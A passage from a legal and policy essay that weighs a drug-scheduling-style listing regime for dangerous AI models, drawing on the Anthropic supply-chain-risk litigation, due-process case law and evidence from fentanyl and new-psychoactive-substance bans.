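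Judge Rita Lin applied the *Mathews* test and found that officials should have heard from Anthropic before designating it. They had shown no urgency, and the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards in section 3252. It claimed to have ruled out less intrusive measures, but its records contained no discussion of any, and the wrong official had provided the risk assessment. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

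The D.C. Circuit gave much more weight to the government's judgement. When it refused to suspend the label in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 Act and the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote the court's opinion in *Ralls*, dissented.

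The disagreement may arise partly because the statutes differ: section 3252 is about sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 Act refers to "any person". Even so, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress itself described the threats it had in mind.

Lin's reasoning on notice is more convincing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. With that much time, officials could have taken three days to ask Anthropic whether it could switch Claude off. The long transition doesn't prove that there was no danger, however, because an army can't replace important software overnight.

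On 3 September, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). He was right at least about the label under the 2018 Act, which was not at issue in Lin's court. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case about that label. It argues that the panel gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

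For now, someone drafting an AI law should assume that courts may uphold an emergency procedure that Congress has expressly authorised, even if the company is notified only after it is used.

### Can a defendant argue that A should never have been listed?

Suppose A's developer keeps selling the model despite the listing, and argues at its trial in September that the agency ran the tests incorrectly. Whether the judge can consider this argument depends mainly on the wording of the statute and on whether the developer had an earlier chance to make it.

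In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), meat sellers were prosecuted for selling beef above the wartime maximum price. Congress had allowed challenges to the price rules only through a protest to the price administrator within 60 days, followed by an appeal to a special court. The defendants hadn't used that procedure, and the Supreme Court held that they couldn't challenge the rule at trial. Later that year, Congress let defendants ask the trial judge for permission to challenge the rule in the special court.

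*Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978) gave defendants more scope to challenge a rule. The government accused a demolition company of breaking an asbestos rule. The Clean Air Act required challenges to such rules within 30 days and prohibited them at trial. The Supreme Court still let the company argue that the rule wasn't an "emission standard", the only kind of rule the charge could be based on, and the company won. Justice Lewis Powell doubted that the 30-day limit was fair to small contractors who would never see the Federal Register. Under a similar AI law, a defendant might be unable to dispute A's test scores but could argue that A wasn't the kind of model the agency had power to list.

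The Court went further in *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987). The defendants had returned to the United States after being deported, which is a crime. At their deportation hearing, the immigration judge hadn't properly explained their options, and they gave up their right to appeal without understanding it. By five votes to four, the Court held that prosecutors can't use an agency's decision as conclusive proof of an element of a crime if the defendant never had a meaningful chance to have a court review that decision. It described *Yakus* as a wartime case in which review had been available in another court.

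In *Touby*, defendants could challenge a temporary drug listing only at trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote separately that his vote depended on their being able to challenge the substance of the listing order there. If Congress also barred direct suits against AI model listings, it would be wise to write the right to raise this challenge at trial into the statute.

By contrast, the law on terrorist groups prohibits anyone charged with giving material support from questioning the group's designation. In *United States v. Afshari* (2005), the Ninth Circuit applied this rule to people accused of raising money for the People's Mojahedin, even though the D.C. Circuit had found that the State Department violated the group's right to due process. The court reasoned that the crime was supporting a designated group and that the group could bring its own challenge.

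Congress can therefore probably require A's developer to challenge the listing in one court within a short time, and bar it from repeating its arguments at trial. The case for applying the same limits to a hospital or a person who downloaded A is much weaker, despite *Afshari*, because they may have learned of the listing after the deadline. A fair statute would let defendants challenge the listing at trial unless they had already had a real opportunity to do so.

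Waiting until trial to challenge the listing would still be risky for the developer, since it would be guilty if the judge upheld the listing. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the developer wouldn't have that option, because people generally have to obey a judge's order, even a wrong one, until a higher court overturns it.

### What is left for the jury?

The Constitution entitles a defendant to have a jury decide every element of a serious crime. If the element is that A was on the list, the jury decides only whether A was listed when it considers that element.

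| Question | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| Was A on the list when the defendant deployed it? | The jury, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Did the agency have power to list A, and did it follow the required steps? | The judge, if the defendant can raise this at trial |
| Did the evidence reasonably support the listing? | The judge, if the defendant can raise this, usually with deference to the agency |
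| Is A dangerous? | The agency, before the trial |

Justice Wiley Rutledge objected in *Yakus* that Congress shouldn't use courts to convict people while forbidding those courts to consider whether the rule was valid. A similar objection applies to the jury's role. The reason for punishing A's developer is that A is dangerous, but the developer could go to prison without any juror considering whether A is dangerous. Juries also protect people against officials who abuse their powers, and Lin's finding of retaliation suggests that an AI company might need that protection.

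Drug prosecutions already work this way. The jury decides whether the powder was flualprazolam, not whether flualprazolam should be legal. Someone who knowingly defies a public ban has done something wrong even if the product turns out to be safe, much as a driver can be guilty of speeding on an empty road. The objection is therefore weak if the developer had a fair hearing before an independent judge, but strong otherwise.

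Congress could let the jury decide part of the question of a model's danger. Deploying a listed model might carry a maximum of two years in prison, rising to ten if the model could materially help someone cause mass casualties. Since 2000, the Supreme Court has required a jury to find almost any fact that raises the maximum sentence. A prosecutor seeking more than two years would therefore have to prove to the jury that A could provide such help.

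### Acting first and hearing the developer soon

The Center for American Progress proposes three safeguards: disclosure, judicial review and possible congressional override. It wants them to cover models with published weights and to apply whatever statute the government uses. Otherwise an administration could avoid them by choosing an older law. It also warns that a president could block one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one. The agency should therefore have to publish the listing immediately, with an unclassified summary of the evidence and the results of the same tests on rival models.

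A congressional override would be hard to arrange. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without sending the measure to the president, who can veto it. Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. An expiry date would be more reliable, because the agency would have to justify the listing again to keep it.

Officials could object that all this takes too long when anyone can copy A's weights in a few hours. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI, and litigation is slow too. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case even after expediting it. But the government wouldn't have to wait if an emergency listing could take effect before a hearing. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days, and can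 extend it once by the same length for good cause. An emergency listing could follow the same timetable and lapse unless a judge approved it after hearing from the developer.

The judge should also treat downloads differently from access through the developer's servers. If the evidence were doubtful, the judge could let the developer reopen A to known customers while the case continued, because the developer could switch the service off again if it lost. The download page should stay closed until the final ruling.

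## Could a list keep pace with new models?

A list could keep pace with a handful of leading models while they run only on their developers' servers, because the agency would know whom to contact and each developer could switch its model off the same day. It would fall behind once anyone published a dangerous model's weights. Drug scheduling has had mixed results. Some drugs became scarcer after governments listed them, but sellers often switched to others, and total drug deaths kept rising in the years researchers have studied most closely.

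### New drugs and slow listings

Chemists design new psychoactive substances to imitate older, controlled drugs. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026) counts 1,525 of them in reports from 155 countries and territories. The *World Drug Report 2026* (UNODC, 2026) found 755 on the global market in 2024, including 118 that nobody had identified before, or about ten a month.

New drugs stay on a national market for less than two years on average, according to UNODC. DEA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that temporarily listing a single new fentanyl relative typically took more than a year (*Synthetic Opioids*, 2021). On those figures, a listing would arrive in the second half of a drug's time on the market. But the drugs DEA lists probably last longer than average, since listing a drug that disappears within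 months isn't worth the effort.

People can die before a regulator lists a dangerous drug. When the DEA listed the stimulant N-ethylpentylone on 31 August 2018, it had already linked the drug to 151 overdose deaths since 2015 (DEA 2018). It had published its notice only that June, so most of the delay came before the statutory 30 days began.

The nitazenes, a family of opioids that chemists first made in the 1950s, reached the recreational market in 2019. DEA temporarily listed eight of them between August 2020 and April 2022. It listed two more in July 2024. New nitazenes are still arriving, and nine countries on five continents recently reported one called protodesnitazene to UNODC.

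### Did the fentanyl class listing work?

In February 2018, DEA listed fentanyl-related substances as a class so that it would no longer have to list each new one by name. GAO found that forensic laboratories' reports of such substances that DEA had not listed by name fell 89%, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019.

Much of that fall comes from a change in what GAO counted. Shortly before the class order, DEA listed 11 fentanyl relatives by name, so GAO's later figure excluded them. Laboratories reported those 11 another 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Adding them back gives 5,852 reports, only 17% fewer than before. This rough comparison suggests that the reported fall greatly overstates the effect of the class listing.

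The number of new variants is better evidence. DEA identified 26 between the start of 2016 and January 2018, and 12 in the next two and a half years. One of the earlier drugs, acryl fentanyl, accounted for 2,149 laboratory reports in two years, more than four times the total for all 12 later ones. Both differences are what one would expect if chemists no longer had a reason to keep altering the molecule.

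GAO did not try to establish the cause. It had data for only two years after the order, and China, a major source of these drugs, announced its own class ban in May 2019. Prices, laboratory methods and police priorities could also have affected the figures.

Deaths rose even as the number of variants fell. In 2018, deaths involving fentanyl itself rose while deaths involving its relatives fell. Synthetic opioids other than methadone killed more than 50,000 people in the United States in the year to July 2020, over twice as many as in the year to January 2017. Street sales of fentanyl were already illegal, so traffickers had less reason to sell its relatives once those were equally illegal.

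Supply routes also shifted from China toward Mexico. US customs officers seized fentanyl or its relatives arriving from China 352 times in the 2018 fiscal year and 10 times in the first ten months of the 2020 fiscal year. Seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669 over the same period. Seizures from China had begun falling well before China's ban took effect, and the customs data don't separate fentanyl from its relatives.

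Prosecutors seldom used the class listing. GAO found eight cases by December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) reports that 248 people were sentenced for trafficking fentanyl relatives of any kind in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, three of them for drugs in the class. Later sentencing data generally don't show whether DEA had listed a drug by name or only through the class. The small number of cases could mean that the listing deterred sellers, or that it added little to the existing list of named drugs.

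### What sellers and users did next

*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) examined drugs that laboratories detected in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from 2007 to 2022. Britain usually banned new drugs before China did, but detections tended to fall only after the Chinese ban. The clearest case is synthetic cannabinoids, many families of which China banned in May 2021. Detections fell from 112 that year to 14 in 2022.

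The study compares dates and uses no formal statistical tests, because the British, Chinese and UN bans came so close together. Its evidence is also mixed, since some stimulants were disappearing before China acted, and four fentanyl analogues kept appearing for years after China banned them in 2015. Still, it makes sense that stopping production would have more effect than a ban in one importing country.

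Rock and colleagues also suggest that Britain's 2016 ban on selling almost any new psychoactive drug led some users to return to cocaine. Cocaine detections rose from 597 in 2016 to 1,779 in 2022. But detections had already more than doubled between 2010 and 2015, so the ban can't explain the whole increase.

Experience in Germany was similar. *“Spice”-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany* reports that one synthetic cannabinoid, 5F-ADB, was still widely available nearly three years after Germany listed it. Its availability dropped when international controls followed in late 2018, but a closely related compound soon replaced it. Germany also banned whole classes of new drugs in 2016. *Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level* draws on interviews with 193 drug users, addiction workers and law enforcement officials. Most of them saw little practical change for users, although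 the law did affect the market.

A class ban can push chemists towards a different class. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* links the American and Chinese bans on fentanyl's relatives to the emergence of other synthetic opioids, including nitazenes. After China banned the nitazene class in July 2025, UNODC (2026) saw more of another family, the orphines. One of them, cychlorphine, is more potent than fentanyl and had turned up in 78 fatal overdoses by May 2026. But cychlorphine had been appearing more often since 2024, so China's ban may only have accelerated a change already under way.

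### The cost to researchers

DEA approved all 28 applications to study fentanyl-related substances received between February 2018 and January 2020. According to GAO, the median wait after a complete application was 56 days, and the longest was 216 days. Researchers also need approval from their state and institution, which can bring the total wait to more than a year. About 70% of the applications DEA received in 2019 were incomplete at first, partly because the rules confused applicants.

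A perfect approval rate doesn't count researchers who never applied. One scientist told GAO he had no schedule I registration because his small institution couldn't help him through the process. Others said students and junior researchers chose different subjects. DEA disputed that the rules had impeded research on fentanyl-related substances and pointed to 819 active schedule I researchers. Neither side could show how much research would have happened without the listing.

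Public objection can stop a listing. In August 2016 DEA announced that it would temporarily list the two main active compounds in kratom, a plant whose leaves some people take for pain or opioid withdrawal. Users protested, and members of Congress objected. In October DEA withdrew the plan and asked for public comments. Ten years later it proposed listing only one of the compounds, and only above a threshold. The waiting period let DEA hear from people it had not consulted, though their protests didn't prove that kratom was safe. Listing a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would provoke a much larger reaction, and the AI regulator would need to separate evidence about danger from complaints about inconvenience.

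A two-month wait for permission would harm independent AI safety research more than drug research, because a developer may have switched off the model by the time a researcher is allowed to test it, while a chemist can still buy the drug after registering. Exempting researchers from prosecution would not help, because an exemption does not give them access to the model. The statute would have to require the developer to keep a restricted version running for approved testers, at least while a challenge to the listing continued.

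The exemption would also have to start on the day a model is listed. In 2019, a group of federal agencies recommended letting scientists who already held a schedule I or II registration keep working on a newly listed drug until DEA decided on their application. They also recommended that one registration cover a researcher's staff and several buildings on a campus, and that it permit making small quantities. An AI law would need equivalent provisions. Testers often fine-tune a model to see whether its safeguards can be removed, which creates a derivative model. They also usually run the model on a cloud company's computers. If the exemption covered only the named researcher and the original weights, an ordinary safety test could be a crime for the researcher, a colleague or the cloud company.

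Security conditions would be reasonable, since a careless laboratory could leak the weights. But the agency should approve organisations in advance for any listed model rather than one model at a time. GAO found that changing an existing drug registration took longer than getting a new one.

### How fast do AI models change?

In June 2026, OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 came 17 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. If the government had issued a 30-day notice about Fable 5 on its release day, the notice would still have had 13 days left when GPT-5.6 appeared.

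Capabilities also spread to smaller models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1's release. They wrote in July 2025 that nearly every other frontier company had adopted the method behind o1, which OpenAI had introduced the previous September. One was the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, so a downloadable Chinese model using the method followed the closed American one by less than ten months. Using the same method doesn't guarantee the same abilities, but an agency that lists a closed model should expect a downloadable rival within a year.

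Serious testing can be fairly quick when the testers have access. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Twenty people working full time could do 3,000 hours of testing in under four weeks, which would fit within the 30 days of early access in the June executive order. A trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work would take longer, because people have to do the experiments. Testing also has to continue after release, since a dispute about a jailbreak arose three days after Fable 5 was released, despite the earlier testing.

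These periods are short by the standards of drug law. HHS took more than three years to evaluate flualprazolam. An evaluation that long would be useless for a model that its developer might replace within months. The 45-day provisional order in the July FRONTIER text fits the pace of releases much better, as does DEA's 30-day notice if the tests are already complete when it begins.

### A listing that takes six months

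Suppose the agency starts testing Model A when it comes out on 1 March but doesn't list it until 1 September. A's developer releases a stronger successor five months after A, and Model C matches A after four months. These intervals are assumptions, but none is unrealistic.

| Date | The agency | If A runs only on its developer's servers | If A's weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | Starts testing A | The developer can cut off any customer | Strangers have copies within hours |
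| 1 May | Finds that A can help a novice make a pathogen | The developer could agree to pause A | People have fine-tuned A into Model B and others |
| 1 July | Receives the scientific office's agreement | Model C matches A | Model C matches A |
| 1 August | Publishes a 30-day notice | The successor replaces A | The notice tells criminals which model to download |
| 1 September | Lists A | A goes offline, if anyone is still using it | Lawful websites remove A, but private copies remain |

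By the time the listing takes effect, the public has had A for 184 days and most customers have already stopped using it. If the agency begins testing the successor on 1 August and again needs six months, it will list that model on 1 February, a month after the developer releases the next one. If an agency takes longer to list a model than the developer takes to replace it, every ban will apply to a model that has already been replaced.

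Dropping the 30-day notice would save only one month of the six. Testing A before its release would save two months, and including the scientific office in those tests could save most of another two. Congress would therefore save more time by requiring early access than by shortening the notice, and the developer would keep its chance to reply.

An emergency listing on 1 May would help a great deal if A ran only on its developer's servers. It would help less if the weights were public, though it might prevent some later downloads. Even a late listing would have some use, because the agency could prosecute someone who put A back online in October.

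### Few makers, free copies

AI regulators have one large advantage over the DEA because they know who runs the companies that make frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten such companies in America, while an illegal drug can come from an unknown laboratory on another continent. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving a letter, whereas the drug 5F-ADB remained on sale in Munich for years after Germany banned it.

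Most AI customers would also be easier to satisfy than drug users. Someone who wants a powerful opioid may accept a more dangerous one when the first disappears, whereas a person who uses Model A to write letters can move to a safe model without losing much. But someone who wanted A's help with a weapon will look for Model C or a private copy. A fall in A's total use would therefore be a poor measure of whether listing it had made anyone safer.

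The advantage disappears once a model's weights are public, because shutting down the developer no longer reduces the supply. China's ban on synthetic cannabinoids shrank the supply because every dose had to come from a factory.

Foreign models would put the United States in Britain's position. If a company abroad published the weights of a dangerous model, a US listing could forbid American websites from offering it and American companies from selling access to it. But anyone could still download it from foreign websites, and only the other country's government could have stopped the release. Rock and colleagues' findings suggest seeking agreements with the countries where developers work before the weights are public.

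### Listing models, classes or developers

Naming one model at a time gives clear notice, but it is the slowest method. A class listing would apply to A's successor and to C on the day they came out, provided someone had tested them. It would reduce the incentive to make small changes to escape the list, as the fentanyl order seems to have done. Prosecutors would also not have to argue that an unlisted model was similar to a listed one. Officials told GAO about three prosecutions over the same unlisted drug. Two juries found it was an analogue and one found it was not.

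Listing a whole class will also cover things nobody has examined. By March 2021, HHS had evaluated 15 members of the fentanyl class, out of possibly thousands, and found all 15 dangerous. But DEA has listed by name 31 fentanyl relatives that would otherwise have fitted the class description, and five of them are in schedule II because doctors use them. If DEA had listed the class before anyone studied those five, it would have put useful medicines in schedule I. A class of AI models would probably include a larger number of useful products.

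Correcting a mistaken listing is possible but slow. DEA temporarily listed two fentanyl relatives in 1985 and removed them the next year after finding no evidence of abuse potential. It listed another drug, TFMPP, in 2002 and removed it 18 months later. GAO found no case of DEA removing a permanently listed drug from schedule I for low abuse potential. The federal agencies' 2019 proposal would have required DEA to act within 90 days when HHS found that a fentanyl relative had no abuse potential. An AI class listing needs a similar deadline, probably a shorter one.

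Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, and suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. That list would need few changes, because new frontier companies appear much less often than new models. They compare AI with banking rather than with drugs. A drug usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise the whole firm.

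Supervising the company also covers dangers that a list of models would miss. A spy could steal the method for training a powerful model before the model exists. A company could combine two models that aren't alarming alone, one good at planning and the other trained on dangerous biology. Dozens of small models working together could do what one large listed model does.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to rules triggered by dangerous properties also applies to a listing law. If finding a dangerous ability can get a model banned, the developer has a reason not to look for it. Mandatory outside testing would reduce that temptation, but inspectors will often depend on what the company's own researchers know. Congress could help by protecting developers that report a danger promptly, for example by letting them fix it before the agency considers a listing.

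Company supervision would miss a small firm reselling A, so the two approaches work better together. Continuous supervision would give the agency test results before release, and the agency could reserve criminal listings for the few models too dangerous to supply. A registry would help with the derivatives. McKernon and colleagues propose grouping models into families and requiring businesses that use a frontier model to check that its developer has registered it. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. That may be enough for a general record, but the agency would have to mark a newly listed model in the registry the same day. Otherwise, a business could check the registry in August and unknowingly deploy a model that had been illegal since June.
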